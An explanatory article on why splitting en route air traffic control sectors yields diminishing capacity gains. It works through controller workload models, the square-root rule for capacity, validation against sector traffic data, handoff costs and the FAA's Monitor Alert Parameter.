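# Diminishing capacity gains from splitting air traffic control sectors

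## Sectors, controllers and how capacity is counted

To keep aircraft apart, air traffic control divides airspace into blocks called sectors, and one controller or a small team is responsible for every aircraft in each sector. When traffic outgrows a team, managers usually split the sector into two or more smaller ones, each with its own team. This adds capacity, but each further split tends to add less than the one before, because flights cross more boundaries, teams spend more time agreeing on how aircraft will cross them, and aircraft are more densely packed in each small sector. Most research on the problem concerns en route control, which handles flights between the airspace around one airport and the airspace around the next.

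### The sector and its team

NASA's *How Air Traffic Control Works* counts 21 en route control centers in the United States, each with many sectors, some side by side and some stacked at different altitudes. Each sector has its own radio frequency. A crew flying from San Francisco to Washington may talk to more than twenty controllers.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs the American system. Its rules for control centers, *Part 2. Air Route Traffic Control Centers*, require managers to draw boundaries that contain the longest possible stretches of airway and to share the workload fairly among sectors. A typical sector team has two positions. The radar controller talks to pilots, gives instructions and manages the sector as a whole. The radar associate plans ahead from flight data and speaks by phone to neighboring sectors. At busy times a coordinator may join them. According to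 *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities* of the FAA controllers' handbook, the tasks stay the same whether one, two or three people work the sector. Extra colleagues can share the work without reducing it, and all the pilots still speak to one person on one frequency. This helps to explain why the most common way to add capacity, according to Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007) in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, is to split the sector, which adds a new frequency and an independent team.

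When a flight moves from one sector to the next, one sector team transfers responsibility for it to another in a handoff. A signal flashes at the receiving sector. If the controller there sees no problem, they accept the aircraft with a keystroke, and the outgoing controller tells the pilot to change frequency. Other handoffs take more work. The aviation site AVweb describes an airliner heading east from Amarillo, Texas, that is still climbing when it reaches the boundary between the Albuquerque and Fort Worth centers. Fort Worth already has traffic at about 26,000 feet, so its controller calls Albuquerque before accepting. In such cases the receiving controller asks for a different heading or altitude and accepts the aircraft only after the change is made. Coordination is the term for exchanges like this, in which two sector teams settle how an aircraft will approach or cross their boundary.

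### Why workload sets the limit

En route controllers in the United States generally keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If that spacing were the only constraint, the sky could hold far more traffic than it does. Welch and colleagues assumed slightly wider margins, 7 nautical miles and about 1,200 feet, at which each aircraft needs roughly 30 cubic nautical miles. At the busiest moment they recorded in the high-altitude sectors of a region that includes the northeastern United States, there was one aircraft for every 2,700 cubic nautical miles. Regional averages hide crowded spots, but the gap is also wide within single sectors. A sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles typically peaks at 16 aircraft, while spacing alone would allow more than 300. Moving aircraft on crossing paths could never use all of that room, but a twentyfold difference still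 leaves a great deal of slack.

The controllers' time runs out much sooner. Each aircraft creates handoff tasks once, as it passes through, and recurring tasks for as long as it stays: monitoring it, steering it (vectoring) and spacing it behind others. Pairs of aircraft create conflict tasks. A conflict is a predicted loss of the required separation, and the team has to spot it, decide which aircraft moves and put both flights back on course afterward. Workload intensity is the fraction of a team's time that tasks take up. Researchers estimate it by multiplying how often each kind of task occurs by how long it takes.

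Physical room matters more where controllers lack radar or similar surveillance, as over much of the ocean. ICAO's *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity*, a set of slides from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, lists sideways separations of 15 to 100 nautical miles for such airspace. The slides list controller workload as the key driver of capacity where traffic is dense or complex, which is where one would want to split a sector.

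### Three measures of capacity

Capacity is the most traffic a sector team can safely handle. It can be measured in three ways, so a capacity figure needs a unit. The entry rate is the number of aircraft that enter the sector per hour. The aircraft count, or occupancy, is the number in the sector at one moment. ICAO's draft *Asia/Pacific Regional Guidance for Assessment of Airport Capacity and Airspace Capacity* (2026) allows either of these measures for en route airspace. The third measure is workload, usually given in minutes of work per hour.

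Transit time, the average time an aircraft spends inside the sector, connects the first two. In steady flow,

entry rate = aircraft count ÷ transit time.

A Brazilian example in the ICAO slides can be extended to show all three measures. Each aircraft takes 12 minutes to cross the sector and needs six nine-second radio exchanges, or 54 seconds of the controller's time. The method treats 60% of the controller's time as available, which is 432 seconds in every 12 minutes, enough for eight aircraft. The sector's capacity is therefore eight aircraft at a time, or 40 entries an hour, and at that level the radio exchanges fill 36 minutes of every hour.

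If the transit time falls to six minutes and the entry rate stays at 40 an hour, the aircraft count drops to four, but just as many pilots call in and sign off. The sector can therefore look much less busy by aircraft count even though its entry rate hasn't changed.

Real traffic is rarely steady, so the equation holds only for averages. In *Hourly Entry Count Versus Occupancy Count Relationship*, a study for the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, Dalichampt and Plusquellec (2007) give an example with 32 entries an hour in which the aircraft count ranges from 3 to 12.

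Bunching of this kind is the main weakness of the entry rate. SKYbrary's *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* (2025), an article in an online reference work on aviation safety, describes a sector with a capacity of 40 aircraft an hour that receives 31 in one hour and 30 in the next. Both figures are below capacity, but if most of those flights arrive around the turn of the hour, the team is overloaded then and idle before and after. An aircraft count would show the peak, but it treats all aircraft alike, and four that are climbing and descending through one another's altitudes can demand more attention than eight in level cruise. A workload measure allows for such differences but requires many more assumptions about what controllers do and how long it takes them.

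*Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation* (Flynn, Benkouar and Christien, 2003) shows how much those assumptions matter. EUROCONTROL's simulation tool replays a day of traffic, assigns a preset duration to each controller task and adds up the minutes. Its users could then derive an hourly capacity either by looking at the busiest hour or by fitting a curve through the whole day. For one of the 14 sectors compared, the first method gave 36 entries an hour and the second gave 49. For the other 13, the two results differed by seven or fewer. A published sector capacity is an estimate, and a difference of a few flights an hour between two sectors may only reflect a difference in method.

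### When a team is full

No team can safely spend every minute on tasks. In simulations D. K. Schmidt ran in the 1970s, controllers reported that a sector had reached its maximum load when tasks took about 80% of the available time. *En Route Sector Capacity Model* (Welch, 2015), a report for the FAA, still uses that figure.

The limit is set below 100% partly because tasks arrive at irregular times. In a basic queueing model with random arrivals and random task lengths, a new task's average wait is 2.3 times the average task length when the server is busy 70% of the time, 4 times at 80% and 9 times at 90%. A pilot's request can often wait that long, but a conflict between aircraft may not be able to.

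Other sources set a lower threshold. Flynn and colleagues count 70%, or 42 minutes of work in an hour, as overload, and SKYbrary gives a normal threshold of 40 to 45 minutes, with the rest of the hour reserved for unexpected work. Schmidt's own 1978 study gives the lower figure some support. Lee, Kolling and Lewis report in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* that the average delay to a task in that study rose rapidly once controllers were busy 65 to 75% of the time. They also cite later experiments, on people redirecting cruise missiles and supervising several unmanned aircraft, that found a similar limit near 70%. The ICAO slides describe an FAA workload model with a higher threshold of 90%, or 810 seconds of tasks in 15 minutes. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because each method has its own list of tasks and some average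 over longer periods.

Welch fitted a workload model to the peak aircraft counts of American sectors and found that any workload limit would fit equally well, because the estimated task times scale with the limit. Traffic records therefore cannot establish the 80% figure, which had to come from Schmidt's simulations. It is best read as a convention with some experimental support, and it applies to short bursts of work. In the New York center on one July day in 2007, few peaks above 13 aircraft lasted more than two minutes. A team that can handle 16 aircraft briefly may be unable to do so for an hour.

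### One sector becomes two

SKYbrary's article on capacity gives an illustrative example in which a sector with a capacity of 40 aircraft an hour is split into two parts with a capacity of 30 each, for a total of 60. The split doubles the number of teams, and so their total working time, but raises capacity by only half. Doubling the capacity would have given 80 aircraft an hour, and the shortfall of 20 needs an explanation.

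The combined capacity of split sectors is not a simple sum, partly because of coordination. SKYbrary's *ATM Sector Management* (2025) notes that a split leaves each team with fewer aircraft on its frequency but increases the coordination between sectors. SKYbrary's *Sectorisation* also cites the direction of traffic and the flight time inside each sector.

The direction of traffic also affects how many flights the total of 60 entries represents. If the split runs along the flow, each aircraft passes through only one of the new sectors, so 60 entries are 60 flights and the region gains 20 an hour. If the split runs across the flow, each aircraft passes through both sectors and counts as two entries, so the region can handle only 30 flights an hour, fewer than before the split. Most real splits fall somewhere between. If a quarter of the flights cross both sectors and the load is even, 60 entries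 represent 48 flights. If half of them do, the figure is 40, and the split adds no capacity. A split across the flow increases capacity only when each new sector can accept more entries an hour than the old one did, which is possible because each aircraft stays for a shorter time and requires less work while it is there.

Splitting a sector by altitude can appear to add much more capacity than the split in SKYbrary's example. In January 2025 the FAA divided a busy sector of its Jacksonville center at about 37,000 feet. The ICAO slides give the old sector a peak capacity of 21 aircraft and the two new ones 20 and 21, nearly double in total. A cruising flight stays in one layer, so there is less double counting. But these are planning figures. The FAA's standard threshold, the Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP), is an aircraft count based on transit time, and splitting by altitude hardly changes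 how long a cruising aircraft takes to cross a sector. Such a rule would nearly double the total whether or not the two teams could handle twice the traffic. The slides report "positive results" but give no traffic counts from before and after the split.

### Diminishing returns and a ceiling

Neither example shows what a third or fourth team would add. The gain could shrink with each added team, which is called diminishing returns, or stop altogether, which means capacity has reached a ceiling. Suppose a region handles 40 flights an hour with one team and 60 with two. If it handles 75 with three and 85 with four, returns are diminishing. If it stays at 60 however many teams are added, it has reached a ceiling. Capacity could even drop to 55 if the extra boundaries create more work than the extra people can absorb.

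In SKYbrary's example, total traffic keeps rising even though each team's share falls from 40 entries to 30, so a fall in traffic per team does not mean that capacity has reached a ceiling. Welch and colleagues describe the same pattern in American airspace, where small sectors handle fewer aircraft per controller than large ones but can cope with denser traffic. SKYbrary's warning that sectors cannot be split indefinitely is consistent with either a ceiling or diminishing returns, since managers might stop because another team would add no capacity or because it would add too little to justify its cost. If returns are only diminishing, planners can still add capacity by adding controllers, though each increase costs more, whereas at a ceiling capacity can grow only if the work itself changes.

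## Why four sectors carry only about twice the traffic of one

The capacity gained from a split depends on how each kind of controller work changes as sectors shrink. Welch and colleagues (2007) combined the main kinds of work into one equation for workload intensity. A sector's capacity is the number of aircraft at which the total intensity reaches the highest level a team can safely handle. For square sectors of the same height, four small ones together can hold about twice as many aircraft as the large one they replace, and sixteen can hold about four times as many.

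### Schmidt's earlier model

The equation extends a model, published by Schmidt in the 1970s, that treats the sector team as a server in a queue and control tasks as the customers. Schmidt divided the work into routine tasks and conflicts, and took the task times from the simulations that also produced the 80% limit. Routine work took 28 seconds per aircraft in high-altitude sectors and 46 seconds in low-altitude sectors with arriving traffic. A conflict took 55 seconds in both. The FAA's Technical Center used the model to forecast how many staff and consoles en route control would need as traffic grew.

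Schmidt's model lacked a general way to estimate how often conflicts would occur. Andrews and Welch added one in 1997, based on aircraft speeds and separation distances. Schmidt's model also did not separate handoff tasks from recurring ones, which splitting affects differently. A flight that crosses two small sectors instead of one large one needs two sets of handoff tasks, but it spends the same total time in the air, so it needs no more monitoring. The 2007 model therefore gives recurring tasks their own term.

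### The equation term by term

The workload intensity of a sector team is

G = Gb + τt·N/T + τr·N/P + τc·B·N(N + 1)/Q, where B = 2·Mh·Mv·V.

Each τ (tau) is the average time the team needs for one task of a given kind. The fractions beside the τs are the rates at which those tasks occur.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the 2007 paper |
|---|---|---|
| G | Workload intensity, the share of the team's time taken up by tasks | 0.8 at capacity |
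| Gb | Share taken up by background tasks | 0.1 |
| N | Average aircraft count in the sector | The unknown |
| T | Transit time | Sector length ÷ 550 knots |
| τt | Time for the handoff tasks of one aircraft | 15 seconds |
| τr | Time for one recurring task | 2 seconds |
| P | Interval between recurring tasks for one aircraft | 300 seconds |
| τc | Time to deal with one conflict | 50 seconds |
| Q | Volume of the sector | Varies |
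| Mh, Mv | Horizontal and vertical distances that define a conflict | 7 nautical miles, 1,000 feet |
| V | Average closing speed of two aircraft | 440 knots |

Controllers have background tasks to do no matter how many aircraft are present. These include setting up displays, talking to supervisors, checking that the surveillance equipment works and reading weather forecasts. If these tasks take a fraction 0.1 of a controller's time, they use six minutes of every hour.

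The second term covers handoff tasks, which Welch and colleagues call transition tasks. The team accepts the aircraft, answers the pilot's first call, reads the flight plan and makes an initial plan for the route. Because N/T is the entry rate, this term grows with the number of aircraft that enter the sector per hour, however long each one stays.

Recurring tasks include scanning the traffic, checking that aircraft follow their clearances, steering them around bad weather or restricted airspace, and planning ahead to prevent conflicts. For each aircraft, these tasks take two seconds every five minutes, which is less than 1% of the team's time. This share does not depend on how long the aircraft takes to cross the sector.

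In a conflict task, the team detects the conflict, turns one of the aircraft, checks that the turn creates no new conflict and returns the flight to its route. The number of conflicts can be estimated by drawing an imaginary box around each aircraft, 14 nautical miles wide and 2,000 feet tall. Any other aircraft that enters the box as it moves is in conflict with the first. There are N boxes moving through traffic with a density of roughly N/Q, so the number of conflicts grows roughly with N²/Q. Each conflict involves two aircraft, so the result is halved, which gives the 2 in the formula for B. The average closing speed of 440 knots assumes two opposing streams of traffic at 550 knots, with 72% of the aircraft in one and 28% in the other. About 40% of pairs then fly toward each other at 1,100 knots, and the rest do not close at all.

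In a published example, a sector has a volume of 10,000 cubic nautical miles and a transit time of 20 minutes. With 16 aircraft, background tasks take 6 minutes of every hour, handoffs 12, recurring tasks about 6 and conflicts 23. The total is just over 47 minutes, slightly below the 48 allowed by the 80% limit. With half as many aircraft, handoff and recurring work would halve, but conflict work would drop by nearly three quarters, to 6 minutes.

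### One, four and sixteen sectors

Now take a square block of the same volume, 10,000 feet high. Each side is about 78 nautical miles long, and an aircraft flying parallel to a side at 550 knots crosses the block in 510 seconds, or eight and a half minutes. Background work leaves 0.7 of the team's time for traffic, so at capacity

0.7 = 0.0294·N + 0.0067·N + 0.00141·N(N + 1).

The three terms on the right are handoff, recurring and conflict work. The positive solution of this quadratic equation is N = 12.7 aircraft.

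Suppose managers cut the block into four equal squares. An aircraft crosses each one in half the time, so the handoff coefficient doubles to 0.0588. Each square has a quarter of the volume, so the conflict coefficient quadruples to 0.00563. The recurring coefficient stays the same. The solution drops to 6.5 aircraft per sector, or 26.0 in the block. Cutting each quarter into four gives 3.2 aircraft per sector and 51.2 in the block.

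| Sectors in the block | Aircraft per sector | Aircraft in the block | Extra aircraft per added team | Controllers per 100 aircraft, with two per team | Entries per sector per hour | Flights through the block per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 12.7 | – | 16 | 89 | 89 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 26.0 | 4.4 | 31 | 92 | 183 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 51.2 | 2.1 | 63 | 90 | 361 |

The first team handles 12.7 aircraft. The next three add an average of 4.4 each, and the twelve after that add 2.1 each. With two controllers per team, each controller handles about six aircraft in the undivided block, three with four sectors and fewer than two with sixteen. The number of aircraft per controller falls because, as Welch and colleagues note, a small sector at its limit needs about as large a team as a big one.

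The team in the undivided block spends 22 minutes of every hour on handoffs, and a team in one of the sixteen parts spends 23, although it has only a quarter as many aircraft at any moment. Conflict work rises from 15 minutes to 18. Only recurring work falls, from 5 minutes to just over 1.

### The square-root rule

Handoff work depends on N/T, the aircraft count divided by the transit time, and conflict work depends roughly on N²/Q, where Q is the sector's volume. At a fixed height, the transit time of a square sector is proportional to the square root of its volume. If a sector is split into four equal squares, each has a quarter of the volume and half the transit time. With half as many aircraft in each, N/T and N²/Q stay the same, and so does each team's workload. A sector's capacity, as an aircraft count, is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of its volume, and the four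 sectors together carry about twice the traffic of the original.

If k equal squares replace one, each therefore holds 1/√k as many aircraft, and together they hold √k times as many. Doubling the traffic takes four teams, and tripling it takes nine. This rule is approximate because each team's recurring work shrinks with its aircraft count, which frees some time, while the "+1" in the conflict term matters more when counts are small. In this range the two effects nearly cancel, so sixteen sectors hold 4.04 times as many aircraft as one.

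The same result follows from entry rates. Each sector accepts about 90 aircraft an hour whatever its size, because a smaller sector holds fewer aircraft but they leave sooner. Sixteen sectors can therefore accept about 1,440 entries an hour. But they form a four-by-four grid, so a flight that crosses the block enters four of them, which leaves room for about 360 flights an hour. In general, splitting a block into k square sectors multiplies the available entries by k and the entries each flight needs by √k, so the block can carry about √k times as many flights.

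In SKYbrary's example, a sector that accepts 40 flights an hour is split into parts that accept 30 each. In the 2007 model, a smaller square would accept nearly as many flights as the whole, but total traffic would grow more slowly than the number of sectors because some flights pass through more than one. The model's figure of 90 is also far above SKYbrary's 40 because it describes a short peak in favorable conditions.

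The FAA's Monitor Alert Parameter is based on a similar number. According to Welch, its baseline allows at least 1.5 aircraft per minute of transit time, or 90 an hour, up to 18 aircraft at 12 minutes. This is weak confirmation because managers use the threshold to limit traffic, so the peaks used to fit the 2007 model reflect their decisions.

A constant entry rate also cannot replace the full equation. Majumdar and colleagues proposed measuring capacity by entry rate alone, and derived a rate of 54 level flights an hour per controller from controllers' estimates for one busy European sector. When Welch and colleagues applied that rate to American sectors, it fitted the observed counts poorly because it makes capacity depend only on a sector's length. In their model, the rate changes with shape. A sector four times as long as it is wide accepts about 55 aircraft an hour, and each stays twice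 as long as it would in a square sector of the same volume. The square-root rule therefore applies to sectors of the same shape and height, and a split that changes either can add more or less capacity than the rule predicts.

### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

A square root grows ever more slowly but never stops growing. If the curve in the example continued smoothly, the hundredth team of two controllers would still add capacity to the block, but only about 0.6 of an aircraft. *Determinants of Performance in European ATM* (2023) also reports a "diminishing marginal capacity increase by sector splitting", which it attributes to a nonlinear relationship between sector size and capacity.

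Taken literally, the 2007 equation has an upper limit of nearly 500 aircraft in the example's 10,000 cubic nautical miles. Separation rules would leave room for only about 330, so traffic would reach the separation limit first. The equation's limit is also an artifact of the "+1". Welch and colleagues introduced the "+1" because the aircraft count varies randomly around its average, N. They assumed a Poisson distribution, which is standard for independent random arrivals and makes the average of the squared count N² + N. But an aircraft cannot conflict with itself, so a sector with n aircraft has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the Poisson average of n(n − 1) is N². Using N² in the conflict term removes the equation's limit.

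A more important assumption is that task times stay the same as sectors shrink. Suppose instead that halving the transit time doubled the time each handoff takes, from 15 seconds to 30 in the quarters and 60 in the sixteenths. With everything else unchanged, the block would hold 18 aircraft with four teams and 21 with sixteen, and it would never reach a ceiling of 24 however many teams managers added. The model's lack of a ceiling therefore depends on the unexplained assumption that a handoff takes no longer in a small sector than in a large one.

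Factors unrelated to controllers can also limit capacity. Park and Kim (2025), in *Terminal Control Area Capacity Estimation Model Incorporating Structural Space*, note that most research on airspace capacity treats workload as the main constraint, and they deliberately leave it out. They studied arrivals at Jeju International Airport in South Korea, where routes converge on a runway. They calculated capacities of 9.3 aircraft for one runway direction and 6.9 for the other by dividing the average flight time from the edge of the airspace to the runway by the average time between landings. By this measure, more sector teams increase capacity only if they help aircraft land closer together. The 2007 model concerns en route airspace, and its equation includes no such bottleneck.

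### The test against 455 sectors

Welch and colleagues tested the model on 455 en route sectors in and around the northeastern United States. They calculated each sector's capacity from its volume, height and length. Two sectors of about 10,000 cubic nautical miles, one 170 nautical miles long and the other about 80, had calculated capacities of 16.3 and 12.9 aircraft. To measure traffic, they averaged the aircraft count in each sector over every five-minute period on three weekdays with clear weather, and kept the highest average. Most of these peaks were between 6 and 14 aircraft, with a mean of 9.

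If the model is right, no sector's peak should exceed its calculated capacity. Ten sectors' peaks did, but only two by more than two aircraft. A sector around Toronto had the largest excess, with a peak of 18 aircraft, 8 above its calculated capacity. It reached from the ground to 24,000 feet and contained the city's main airport, so many of its aircraft were flying slowly or changing altitude, and a typical one stayed nearly three times as long as the model assumed. The other, a sector of the Cleveland center, exceeded its capacity by 4. When Welch and colleagues tripled Toronto's transit time and lowered the closing speed from 440 to 300 knots, only these two sectors still exceeded their calculated capacities, each by no more than two aircraft.

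This is a reasonable result for so simple an equation, but the test was lenient. Welch and colleagues had chosen some of the task times to fit the same kind of peak counts, so the agreement partly reflects that fitting. Lowering the closing speed afterward raised the calculated capacity of every sector. Averaging over five minutes also hides shorter peaks, and a limit that traffic seldom exceeds could be too high. The busiest sectors of each size provide better evidence, because they lie close to the calculated curve over a wide range of volumes.

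In the same data, traffic is denser in smaller sectors, as the model predicts. The equation gives a capacity of about 16 aircraft for a long, narrow sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles, and 5 for a sector of 1,000 cubic nautical miles with the same proportions, which is more than three times the density. The observed peak densities rise in a similar way as volume falls. The highest density, equivalent to 172 aircraft in 10,000 cubic nautical miles, is weak evidence of this trend because a single aircraft is enough to produce it in the smallest sector, which has a volume of 58 cubic nautical miles.

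A later discovery further weakens the evidence from small sectors. In August 2008, Welch, Andrews and colleagues explained in *Applications of a Macroscopic Model for En Route Sector Capacity* that the database behind the test often contained only one module of a sector that had several. Many sectors in the test were therefore smaller than the real ones. The researchers considered the comparison sound because they had measured volume and traffic within the same boundaries. But the same controllers were also handling aircraft in the rest of the sector, so a module's peak count does not show how much traffic a full team could manage in so small a space.

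The follow-up also included a first comparison with correct boundaries, for 25 sectors of the New York center on one day in January 2007. By the paper's own scoring rule, the model and the FAA's Monitor Alert Parameter fitted the observed traffic peaks equally well. The model did better in small sectors, where the FAA's thresholds were usually well above the traffic. In large sectors, the model's capacities generally exceeded the observed peaks.

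### The problem of low demand

Peak traffic counts say little about the capacity of a quiet sector. In the follow-up's first refit, which covered 425 sectors, 308 had peaks more than two aircraft below the calculated limit, 115 came within two aircraft of it, and two exceeded it by more than two aircraft. Using measured transit times and allowing for climbing and descending aircraft raised the number of close matches to 195, but 224 sectors still fell well short. The authors attributed some of the shortfall to a lack of traffic and some to local complications the equation omits, but peak counts alone cannot distinguish between these causes.

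A national test had the same difficulty. In *Validation of EnRoute Capacity Model with Peak Counts*, Welch, Andrews and Post (2010) fitted the model to 790 sectors in the 20 continental American centers, using busy summer days in 2007. They fitted it first to the whole country and then to each center separately, with ten days of peaks per sector. In every center, the local fit gave a lower total capacity than the national fit. The difference was small in Boston, Washington and Atlanta, where traffic is heavy. In Seattle, the local fit lowered the estimated capacity of most of the larger sectors by at least five aircraft. Seattle's sectors seldom receive enough traffic to reach their capacity, so a curve fitted to their low peaks will underestimate it, even if the controllers there are no slower than elsewhere. Welch, Andrews and Post concluded that no single set of values would fit the operating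 data of all the centers.

Low demand could make the estimated gain from splitting too high. If large sectors could handle more aircraft than they receive, their true capacity rises faster with sector volume than the observed peaks suggest, and one large sector would be closer to matching four small ones. The FAA's limit of 18 aircraft, which managers may raise by up to three, biases the estimate in the same direction by holding down peaks in large sectors.

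An opposite bias could make the comparison understate what a split would add. Small sectors are most common near major airports, where many aircraft climb, descend and cross paths. Some of their low aircraft counts may reflect this difficult traffic more than small size, and the same sectors might hold more aircraft if the traffic were simpler. All of these tests compare different sectors of different sizes rather than following a single block of airspace before and after managers divided it.

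### How far the result depends on task times

In the follow-up, Welch and colleagues reported that the model's earlier value of two seconds for recurring tasks came from a faulty fit and that the best value was zero. They also lowered the closing speed to 200 knots, which they considered more realistic for organized traffic. In the first refit, the handoff time rose from 15 seconds to 25, and the conflict time from 50 to 104. The data determine only the product of conflict time and closing speed, so halving the speed roughly doubles the fitted conflict time. That fitted time is therefore a poor measure of how long controllers spend on a conflict.

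The follow-up also gives the 2007 paper's miss distance as 5 nautical miles, but the 2007 paper itself gives 7. Only 7 yields the published capacity of 16 aircraft in the first example.

Changes like these affect a sector's capacity much more than they affect the gain from splitting it. The table repeats the calculation for the square block with different task times. The two rows for Schmidt use the 2007 values for everything except the times for routine, recurring and conflict tasks.

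| Task times | One sector | Four sectors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, high-altitude sectors | 9.8 aircraft | 19.2 aircraft | 1.96 |
| Schmidt, low-altitude sectors | 6.8 | 13.5 | 1.97 |
| 2007 model | 12.7 | 26.0 | 2.05 |
| First refit in the 2008 follow-up | 11.0 | 22.0 | 2.00 |

The estimated capacity of one sector varies by almost a factor of two, but the ratio of four-sector to one-sector capacity stays near 2. In the 2008 version the ratio is exactly 2, because that version has no recurring work and uses N² in the conflict term. The square-root rule holds regardless of the exact task times, as long as handoffs and conflicts take up most of a team's time.

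The rule depends more on the mix of tasks. In his 2015 refit, Welch attributed most of the workload to recurring tasks, and with those values four sectors hold about 2.7 times as many aircraft as one. Recurring work comes from the aircraft rather than the sector boundary, so splitting a sector divides that work among teams without adding to it. If controllers did only recurring work, four teams could handle four times the traffic of one.

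## What each handoff costs

Every boundary across a flight's path adds another handoff, so the gain from a split depends partly on how much work each handoff involves.

### The steps of a handoff

The FAA's *Transfer of Radar Identification*, a section of its handbook for controllers, requires the sending controller to complete the handoff before the aircraft enters the next sector. The controller usually offers the aircraft by computer. They must also pass on any assigned heading or speed that isn't in the data block, the label beside the aircraft's radar symbol.

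The receiving controller checks that the label belongs to the right radar target and looks for traffic that the aircraft could meet after crossing. The controller must issue any restriction on how the aircraft enters, as in the Amarillo example, before accepting the handoff. Once the handoff has been started, the sending controller needs the receiving controller's spoken approval to change the aircraft's route, altitude or speed.

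Next, the sending controller must resolve any potential conflict between the aircraft and others in the sector before the pilot changes frequency. The controller reads out the new frequency, and the pilot repeats it, retunes the radio and calls the next sector's controller, who replies. Responsibility for the aircraft often passes a little later than radio contact. According to SKYbrary's *Transfer of Control* (2025), it usually passes when the aircraft crosses the sector boundary, so a pilot may briefly be talking to one team while still flying in the other's airspace.

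The new team also has to learn where the flight is going, when it will climb or descend, and which other aircraft it may meet. The sending team already worked this out for its own sector, but the computer transfers only the flight's data, and the new team has to fit the flight into different traffic. The FAA's newer workload model, which ICAO describes, counts exit tasks separately from entry tasks because each crossing creates work for two teams.

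### Flights that need more than a handoff

An aircraft that only cuts the corner of a neighboring sector may not need a handoff. Its controller can make a "point out" instead, in which the neighbor approves the aircraft's passage but the pilot stays on the original frequency. This avoids two frequency changes, but the neighbor still has to find the aircraft and keep other traffic away from it without being able to speak to its pilot. The first controller then needs approval again for any change of course, altitude or speed. En route controllers can handle the approval by computer, but they have to talk if the neighbor does not respond.

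Flights at unexpected altitudes also take extra work. SKYbrary's *Coordination in ATC* gives the example of an eastbound flight at 43,000 feet, a level normally used by westbound traffic. The next team will usually have to agree to the altitude in advance, and the sending controller may not notice that the flight needs special treatment. When two aircraft may conflict near a boundary, SKYbrary's *Transfer of Communication* advises the two teams to agree on a single solution, including which frequency the pilots will use until they are clear of each other. One controller may then keep talking to an aircraft that has already left that controller's sector.

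The effort of a handoff depends partly on whether both controllers work in the same facility. *User-Efficient Airspace Boundary Specification for Air Traffic Control Facilities* (2013), a MITRE Corporation paper, contrasts the two cases. Controllers in the same room can look at each other's displays or turn and ask. Separate facilities negotiate altitudes, speeds and spacing by voice or data message, which typically takes 5 to 30 minutes. Because this is too slow to repeat for every aircraft, they usually agree on one restriction for a whole stream of traffic and leave it in place for hours. The median flight by a major airline passes through six facilities, not counting control towers. Splitting a sector inside one center adds a boundary within a facility, where coordination takes less effort.

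Standing agreements can remove much of the discussion. SKYbrary's *ATC Unit Coordination* describes letters of agreement and local manuals that specify when flights can cross without individual coordination. In a "silent transfer", controllers don't need to phone if the flight data has arrived in good time and successive aircraft are at least an agreed distance apart. These agreements work best for flights on standard routes and at standard altitudes, and don't help much when an aircraft is avoiding a storm or still climbing when it should have leveled off.

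A handoff is no quicker in a small sector, so it takes up a larger share of each flight's time there. A 15-second handoff is 1.25% of a 20-minute stay and 5% of a 5-minute stay. In *Propagators and Violation Functions for Geometric and Workload Constraints*, a study of software for designing sectors, Flener and Pearson (2014) treat monitoring and conflicts as work inside a sector and coordination as work between sectors. They note that designers may require each flight to stay in a sector for a minimum time so that the coordination is worth the effort.

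### The 36-second rule

The FAA applied a similar idea in its Monitor Alert Parameter, the aircraft count at which traffic managers receive a warning about a sector. The method dates from 1995. It assumes that a sector works best with no more than 25 aircraft in any 15 minutes and no more than 18 in any one minute. Fifteen minutes is 900 seconds, which allows 36 seconds for each of 25 aircraft. The baseline value is therefore

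MAP = 60 × transit time in minutes ÷ 36, with a maximum of 18.

The FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter* (2014) gives these values as whole numbers:

| Average transit time (minutes) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline MAP (aircraft) | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 18 |

Facilities calculated the average transit time from weekday traffic between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. Traffic managers and controllers' representatives had to agree to adjustments of more than the usual three aircraft. The parameter triggers a review but does not forbid further traffic. *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) explains that the FAA's software predicts the number of aircraft in a sector for each minute but uses 15-minute totals for airports.

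The early assumptions came from observers who sat behind controllers with stopwatches, according to Vern Payne, who answered for the FAA in ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025), a record of questions and answers from a two-day meeting. The 36 seconds covers all the work on a flight, including handoffs. At 25 aircraft, it also fills the whole 15 minutes, which no team could sustain. If tasks may fill only 80% of the time, the same flow leaves about 29 seconds per aircraft, close to the 28 seconds that Schmidt used for routine work in high-altitude sectors. The 36 seconds is therefore best understood as an allowance with some slack.

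The allowance is the same for a 3-minute sector as for a 10-minute one, which severely limits the gain from a split across the flow. A sector that every flight crosses in 20 minutes has a MAP of 18, so in steady flow it can pass 18 ÷ 20 × 60 = 54 aircraft an hour. If managers cut it into two consecutive 10-minute sectors, and later into four 5-minute sectors, every flight still passes through all of them, so the flow through the whole row equals the flow through any one. The last column of the table gives the 2007 workload model's result for a 20-minute sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles cut in the same way.

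| Sectors in a row | Transit time in each | MAP of each | Aircraft in all sectors | Flights per hour under MAP | Flights per hour in the 2007 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes | 18 | 18 | 54 | 48 |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 17 | 34 | 102 | 65 |
| 4 | 5 minutes | 8 | 32 | 96 | 83 |

Under the MAP rule, the first split nearly doubles the flow and the second adds nothing. The small drop from 102 to 96 flights an hour comes from rounding. Without rounding, the flow would be 100 flights an hour after either split, because an hour contains one hundred 36-second allowances.

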